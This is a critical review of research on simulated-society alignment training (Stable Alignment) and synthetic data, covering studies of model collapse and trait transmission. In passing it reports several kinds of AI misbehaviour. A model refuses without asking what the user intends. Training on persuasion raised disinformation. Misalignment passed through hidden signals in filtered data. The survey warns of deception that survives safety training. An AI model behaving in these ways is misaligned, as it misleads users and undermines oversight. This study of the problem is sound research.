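Liu and colleagues respond by comparing their results with those from agents that have no memory, which they treat as ordinary distillation, or training a small "student" model on a larger one's output. They report that data from interacting agents made the student learn faster and end up better aligned. This support is thin because the evidence is a training curve scored by a reward model, and elsewhere in the paper they question the accuracy of such models.

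In a more informative test, reported in an appendix, the researchers trained Alpaca on data from a simulation with a single agent. On the ordinary test, Alpaca's score rose from 5.49 to 7.22 with one agent and to 7.35 with the full society, so one agent was enough for about 93% of the gain. On RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of prompts that tend to draw out offensive text, the score rose from 10.6 to 11.5 with one agent and to 13.7 with the society, so one agent provided less than a third of the gain. LLaMA 2, Meta's next model, showed the same pattern. The society seems to add something, but not much on the ordinary test, which is closest to the simulation's own questions. The appendix has no single-agent result for the adversarial test, where it would be most useful.

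Results with Google's PaLM 2 are also consistent with the idea that the gains come from a strong teacher. Stable Alignment raised the medium-sized model's score on the ordinary test from 6.21 to 7.49, but the large model's only from 7.33 to 7.55. The large model may have had less to learn because it was already close to its teachers, although it also had less room to improve on a ten-point scale.

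One version of this objection is that the method still relies indirectly on a reward model, because its agents had been trained with one. Liu and colleagues tested this by using only agents without such training, and the scores hardly changed, at 7.31 and 8.22. The gain is therefore unlikely to come from the agents' reward-model training, but the teachers were still far larger than the student.

The agents in Sandbox don't have to work out norms among themselves, because the researchers supply them. The feedback prompt defines an answer aligned with "shared social values" as harmless, unbiased, honest and helpful, and every agent rates answers on that basis. The instructions to the human raters use almost the same words. Sandbox is closer to an editorial process, in which models repeatedly check drafts against a short list of criteria, than to a society forming a consensus.

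The survey *Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs* classifies Stable Alignment as learning from an environment. Stable Alignment fits at least as well in the survey's separate category for imitation, which includes using a powerful, well-aligned model to generate training data for a weaker one.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they ran their experiments in English and only with text, and that Sandbox treats social norms as fixed. They warn that agents based on public models may mostly reflect mainstream values, and that representing some groups may require models trained on data from those communities. They also write that the model sometimes gives generic answers and should learn to ask what a user intends before refusing. Refusing without asking could be a serious weakness in practice, and none of the main tests measured how often the model refuses harmless requests that sound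 dangerous.

### Criticism and later work

The best-known criticism of simulated social interaction concerns the information each participant has. *Is this the real life?* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of simulating a conversation. In one, a single model receives both characters' goals and secrets and writes the whole exchange. In the other, two agents talk to each other, and each receives only its own character's goals and secrets. GPT-4 rated the single model much better at achieving the characters' goals, and human readers found its dialogue more natural.

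Some of that success came from information no real participant would have. When two strangers had to discover a mutual friend, the single model tended to name the friend almost at once. When they had to bargain over a purchase, it reached a deal 94% of the time, compared with 30% for separate agents. Zhou and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the single model's scripts and had it play the separate agents. The deal rate rose to 93%, but results in the mutual-friend task barely improved, so the model had probably learned to agree.

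This criticism applies only partly to Sandbox, whose agents write separately and have their own memories. But the agents have no competing goals or secrets, and each society runs on copies of one model. Sandbox avoids the problem of the all-knowing author mainly by leaving out situations where private knowledge matters. This omission does little harm to a method for improving single answers, but it weakens the claim to have simulated a human society.

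In *Self-Alignment of Large Language Models via Monopolylogue-Based Social Scene Simulation*, Pang, Tang and colleagues (2024) trained a model without a stronger teacher. In their system, MATRIX, one model plays all the people whom a request might affect, so that it can consider the consequences before answering. They then fine-tune the model on these simulated scenes. In 875 user ratings, their 13-billion-parameter model beat GPT-4 on alignment with human values. This result is stronger evidence that simulation itself can help than the results from Stable Alignment, even though MATRIX has one model play every role, an arrangement that Zhou and colleagues criticise.

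A language model's ratings are a risky substitute for human ratings like these. *SOTOPIA-π* (2024) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that matched a GPT-4 agent at reaching social goals after training on simulated interactions selected using a language model's ratings. The study also found that language-model judges overestimate agents trained for social interaction, which is a reason to give more weight to Stable Alignment's human survey than to the scores that the 2023 version attributes to GPT-4.

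The behaviour that simulated people reward matters as much as their realism. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. One of their methods also trained the models to predict the audience's written comments, much as Stable Alignment's self-critique stage does. Harmful behaviour increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure, despite instructions to stay truthful. In the worst case, the share of social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. Real people chose the trained model's sales pitches in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, so the simulated audience was realistic enough to teach persuasion. Sandbox's agents had instructions to reward honesty and harmlessness, and those instructions probably contributed more to its good results than the social setting did.

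By 2026, researchers were judging simulated users by whether training an assistant with them helps real users. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one assistant with different simulated users and had 283 people compare the results. Training with a language model told to play a user had no detectable benefit, as people preferred that assistant to the untrained one 51% of the time. The figure was 58% when the simulated user had first learned from real users' messages. On an automatic benchmark, using a larger model helped when the simulator was based on real messages but not when it was only told to play a user.

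*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models are too cooperative when they play users. An agent based on GPT-5.5 completed 63.6% of its tasks with real people but 82% to 84% with simulated ones. The team trained a simulator on human conversations, and agents that practised with it averaged 29.54 across eight environments, compared with 26.10 for agents that practised with GPT-5.5. The users in that last comparison were simulated, so the result is less persuasive than the one from Suh and colleagues.

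Sandbox's agents critique answers instead of asking for help, so neither study tests Liu's method directly. But Sandbox's agents are also off-the-shelf models acting on a prompt, and their set-up doesn't use records of how people actually respond to one another's answers.

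## The synthetic-data survey and the work on Gemini and Gemma

Liu's work at Google is harder to assess than his experiments. The main sources are a literature review with eleven authors and his own statement that he helped develop three language models. The review presents its authors' shared view of what research had established and tests nothing new, while a credit on a company's model shows only that someone took part.

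### The survey and its case for synthetic data

*Best Practices and Lessons Learned on Synthetic Data* (Liu, Wei and colleagues) appeared in April 2024. Eight of its eleven authors, including Liu, Denny Zhou and Andrew Dai, list Google DeepMind as their affiliation, which suggests that Liu had joined the company by about then. Diyi Yang and Chenglei Si were at Stanford, and Yanzhe Zhang was at Georgia Tech. The second author is Jerry Wei, not the Jason Wei who worked on Mind's Eye. Liu is first author and the only contact, so he probably led the work, though the opinions in the paper are those of all its authors.

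Liu and colleagues argue that real data is often scarce, expensive or private. Developers can generate synthetic data in any quantity, adjust it (for example, by adding more text in a neglected language) and leave out personal details.

For reasoning, the survey's best example is AlphaGeometry, which was trained on 100 million synthetic examples. It proposes steps in a geometry problem, and a separate program checks them by formal logic. For tool use, the survey describes ToolAlpaca, a simulated environment where AI agents practise choosing and using software tools, producing records for training. In multilingual work, researchers use back-translation. To train an English-to-German translator, they can have a program translate ordinary German text into English to get matched pairs. For alignment, the survey covers Constitutional AI, in which a model writes critiques and feedback based on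 a short list of principles, and this feedback replaces human ratings in RLHF. It also cites Liu's simulated society.

The review describes Liu's earlier work generously. It repeats the claim that Mind's Eye lets small models match models 100 times larger, but doesn't mention how closely the test suited the method.

Synthetic data is also useful for testing. In one project, language models wrote 154 datasets for examining other models' behaviour, and people verified them. LongFact tests the accuracy of long answers by having a language model check them against Google Search. Liu and colleagues conclude that the synthetic evaluations they discuss all correlate strongly with human judgement. That conclusion is too sweeping as a general guide, given the inflated ratings the SOTOPIA-π researchers found.

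### Warnings and recommendations

Liu and colleagues warn that a model trained on false or biased synthetic data may fail on real cases, and that careless generation can amplify existing biases. Synthetic answers can also teach a model to make things up, especially when training forces it to answer questions beyond its knowledge. They also worry that people will use generated text, images and video to impersonate others or spread misinformation.

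On alignment, Liu and his co-authors write that artificial preferences may miss the nuances of human values. Models trained on poor imitations of human preferences may be easier to jailbreak, and may behave deceptively even after safety training. To address these risks, they suggest generating synthetic data in interactive environments that are kept in sync with the real world, and combining it with real data.

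Liu and colleagues also warn that if benchmark questions leak into the training data, a high score may reflect memory instead of ability. Existing checks look for telltale word fragments, so they can miss a question that another model has rephrased. The researchers therefore recommend that developers keep protected, in-house test sets, although outsiders can't check results on a secret test.

Most of the other recommendations are research topics, including how much synthetic data to use, how to make it more varied and accurate, and whether a model can improve itself with data it generates. For scalable oversight, Liu and colleagues suggest using synthetic data to help people supervise systems too complex to monitor by hand. They cite simulated debate, reflection and revision as existing approaches, with Liu's simulated society as the example of revision. They write that future versions should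 cover more situations and kinds of media, and could target particular problems to reduce the amount of data needed. They expect synthetic data to play an "increasingly vital role" in oversight but offer no experiment showing that it makes human supervision more reliable.

Despite its title, the survey contains few practices that a developer could follow directly. It doesn't recommend a proportion of synthetic data or give a procedure for checking a dataset.

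### Model collapse

The survey does not mention model collapse, although researchers had been writing about it since 2023. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues define it in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) as a process in which models' output pollutes the training data of later models. Rare material disappears first, and eventually the output barely resembles the original data.

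The basic cause is sampling. Suppose a phrase makes up one in every 1,000 items, and a model generates 1,000 items to train its successor. The chance that the phrase never appears is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. If each model exactly reproduces the distribution of its training sample, a phrase that drops out once can never return.

Shumailov and colleagues tested this with a 125-million-parameter language model, training each generation on text produced by the one before. Performance on the original Wikipedia text got worse, but only slightly when they kept a random 10% of the original data at every step.

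*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) supports keeping the real data and adding synthetic data to it as a precaution against collapse. In *Position* (2025), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of collapse, some conflicting. They point out that many of the alarming results come from experiments that discard all earlier data after each round, which they consider unrealistic. They still regard the loss of rare data as a real threat.

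*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) is more pessimistic. Its mathematical analysis finds that collapse generally persists when real and synthetic data are mixed, unless the synthetic share shrinks toward zero. This can be reconciled with the case for accumulating data, which is that errors stop growing from one generation to the next. The analysis compares a mixture with the same amount of purely real data, and errors could level off but still be higher than they would have been with real data alone.

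In the largest of these experiments, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters. With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third rephrased web text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same error level 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on ordinary web text alone. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster. Textbook-style text did notably worse on its own, and mixtures containing it showed some of the patterns that collapse theory predicts.

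This evidence supports the survey's advice to combine synthetic and real data, and partly answers its question about quantity. It also undercuts the survey's assumption that more capable models generate better data. Liu and colleagues write that developers usually choose the most capable model for this reason, but Kang and colleagues found that generators larger than about 8 billion parameters did not necessarily produce better training data. The study by Kang and colleagues covers only one round of training on synthetic text, so it doesn't measure what happens over repeated rounds.

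Checking the data offers further protection. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which verified synthetic data substantially outperformed unverified data, and sometimes a full human-written dataset. This supports the survey's emphasis on systems such as AlphaGeometry. Verification helps less with Liu's alignment work, where no program can check the answers.

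### Traits that pass between models

Training data can carry unwanted traits even if it passes a careful check. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) told a "teacher" model to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out everything except the numbers, then trained a "student" copy of the same original model on them. The student named the owl as its favourite animal in more than 60% of its answers, up from 12% before the training.

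The researchers repeated the experiment with a teacher that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. They removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but a judge model still rated about 10% of the student's answers as misaligned, roughly ten times the rate for the comparison models. When the teacher wrote solutions to school mathematics problems instead, the rate was about 8%, even though the researchers had removed wrong answers and any sign of misalignment.

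The effect appeared only when teacher and student had the same base model or closely matched ones. It is therefore unlikely to have affected Stable Alignment, whose teachers and student came from different companies. The risk is greater when a company uses one version of a model to train the next.

Later work suggests the effect is fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by training a small add-on instead of the whole model. The trait transferred only with add-ons of certain sizes, and the effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters. In one test, a model chose wolves 50.4% of the time when the system prompt (the standing instructions given to a model) matched the one used in training. With no system prompt, it chose them 12.9% of the time, close to the original 8.9%.

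Nief and colleagues used open-weight models because OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning service, so their results don't establish what happened in the GPT-4.1 experiments. Cloud and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, one very small training step on a teacher's output moves the student toward the teacher. The proof applies to neural networks in general, not just those trained with LoRA, but it doesn't show how strong the effect is in practice.

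Trait transmission supports the survey's general warning that synthetic data can spread bias, but improving the accuracy and variety of the visible text, as the survey proposes, may not be enough. Developers also need to know which model produced the data and how that model was trained.

### Synthetic data in practice

For *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline* (2025), Kapania, Ballard and colleagues interviewed 19 AI practitioners and 10 responsible-AI experts between May and August 2024, just after the survey appeared. The interviewees gave much the same reasons for using synthetic data as the survey did. One practitioner said that a security expert could spend 45 minutes producing one example of an attack on a model, while an automated system could produce them far more cheaply.

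The interviews also support the survey's call for rigorous testing, mainly by showing how little of it took place. Participants most often looked through some examples by hand, which they called "eyeballing", and several blamed deadlines for this. Some teams used the same or similar models to generate test questions and score the answers, which can hide faults that the models share. This is a serious problem for the scalable oversight envisioned in the survey.

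The survey's claims about control have less support. One practitioner wanted simulated responses reflecting a range of stereotypes, but every response was about tacos because the instructions accidentally included one example mentioning Mexican food. Others found that synthetic data portrayed small or marginalised groups poorly, and one participant described the result as almost "a caricature". These accounts contradict the idea that developers can balance a dataset just by asking a model for more examples. Participants disagreed about model collapse. Some trusted mixtures of good synthetic and real data, while others expected errors to build up. The study shows that these problems occur but doesn't establish how common they are, because all the participants' organisations were in the United States and most of the practitioners worked with text.

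The privacy argument also needs qualifying, because synthetic data can protect privacy only if its makers accept limits on what it can be used for. Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* that a synthetic dataset can't guarantee accurate answers to too many questions about the original without exposing the people in it. Someone with enough accurate statistics can reconstruct individual records, even if every synthetic record is fictional. The US Census Bureau addressed this in 2020 by adding carefully measured noise and preserving only a chosen set of statistics.

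### Alignment data that a model makes for itself

The survey left open whether a model could improve by learning from its own output. *Aligning Large Language Models via Fully Self-Synthetic Data* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that it can. In this method, a model takes on a persona and writes a question that persona might ask. It then writes two answers, picks the better one and trains on that preference. No person or outside model writes or grades the training examples.

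Yin and colleagues applied this to Gemma-2-9B-it, a Google model already trained to follow instructions. A GPT-4 judge compared its answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, and the model's win rate, adjusted for answer length, rose from 51.1% to 69.2%. The unadjusted rate rose more, from 38.1% to 66.0%, so part of that gain probably came from longer answers. Average performance on six general tests barely changed.

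The choice of judge mattered more than the source of the answers. In tests scored by another AI model, Gemma's length-adjusted win rate rose from 56.5% to 70.3% after training on its own preferences. It reached 58.4% when Llama 3 8B picked the better answers and 63.4% when GPT-4o did, so a stronger judge did not necessarily lead to better results.

These results support the survey's suggestion that self-improvement is possible, within limits. AI models judged all the chat tests, the models tested had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the researchers ran only two rounds. The gains also levelled off after about 10,000 examples in a single round. "Alignment" in this study mostly means writing answers that a judge prefers, and the tests did not measure resistance to jailbreaks, a central aim of Stable Alignment.

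### Gemini and Gemma

Liu says he helped develop Gemini 1.0, Gemini 1.5 and Gemma, which is plausible given his time at Google, but he doesn't describe his role. His contributions could be checked against the contributor list in each model's technical report. It remains unconfirmed whether he is listed there, in what role, and whether he is credited on later Gemini models. The extent of his other research at Google DeepMind from 2024 to 2026 is also unconfirmed.

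Even a confirmed listing would reveal little about Liu's role, because hundreds of people contribute to a model of this kind, doing work that ranges from collecting data and writing training software to running safety tests. A label such as "core contributor" might indicate how much someone did, but not what they worked on.

A listing also wouldn't show that Google used the methods Liu developed at Dartmouth. Kapania and colleagues include Google among the companies that have reported using synthetic data or advertised models that can produce it, but that covers many techniques unrelated to Liu's chains of edits or simulated society. The synthetic-data survey mentions Gemma as an example of a small model that benefited from a very large amount of training text, but doesn't explain how Google aligned it. Stronger evidence would be a technical report that describes one of Liu's methods, or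 an account from someone who worked on the training.
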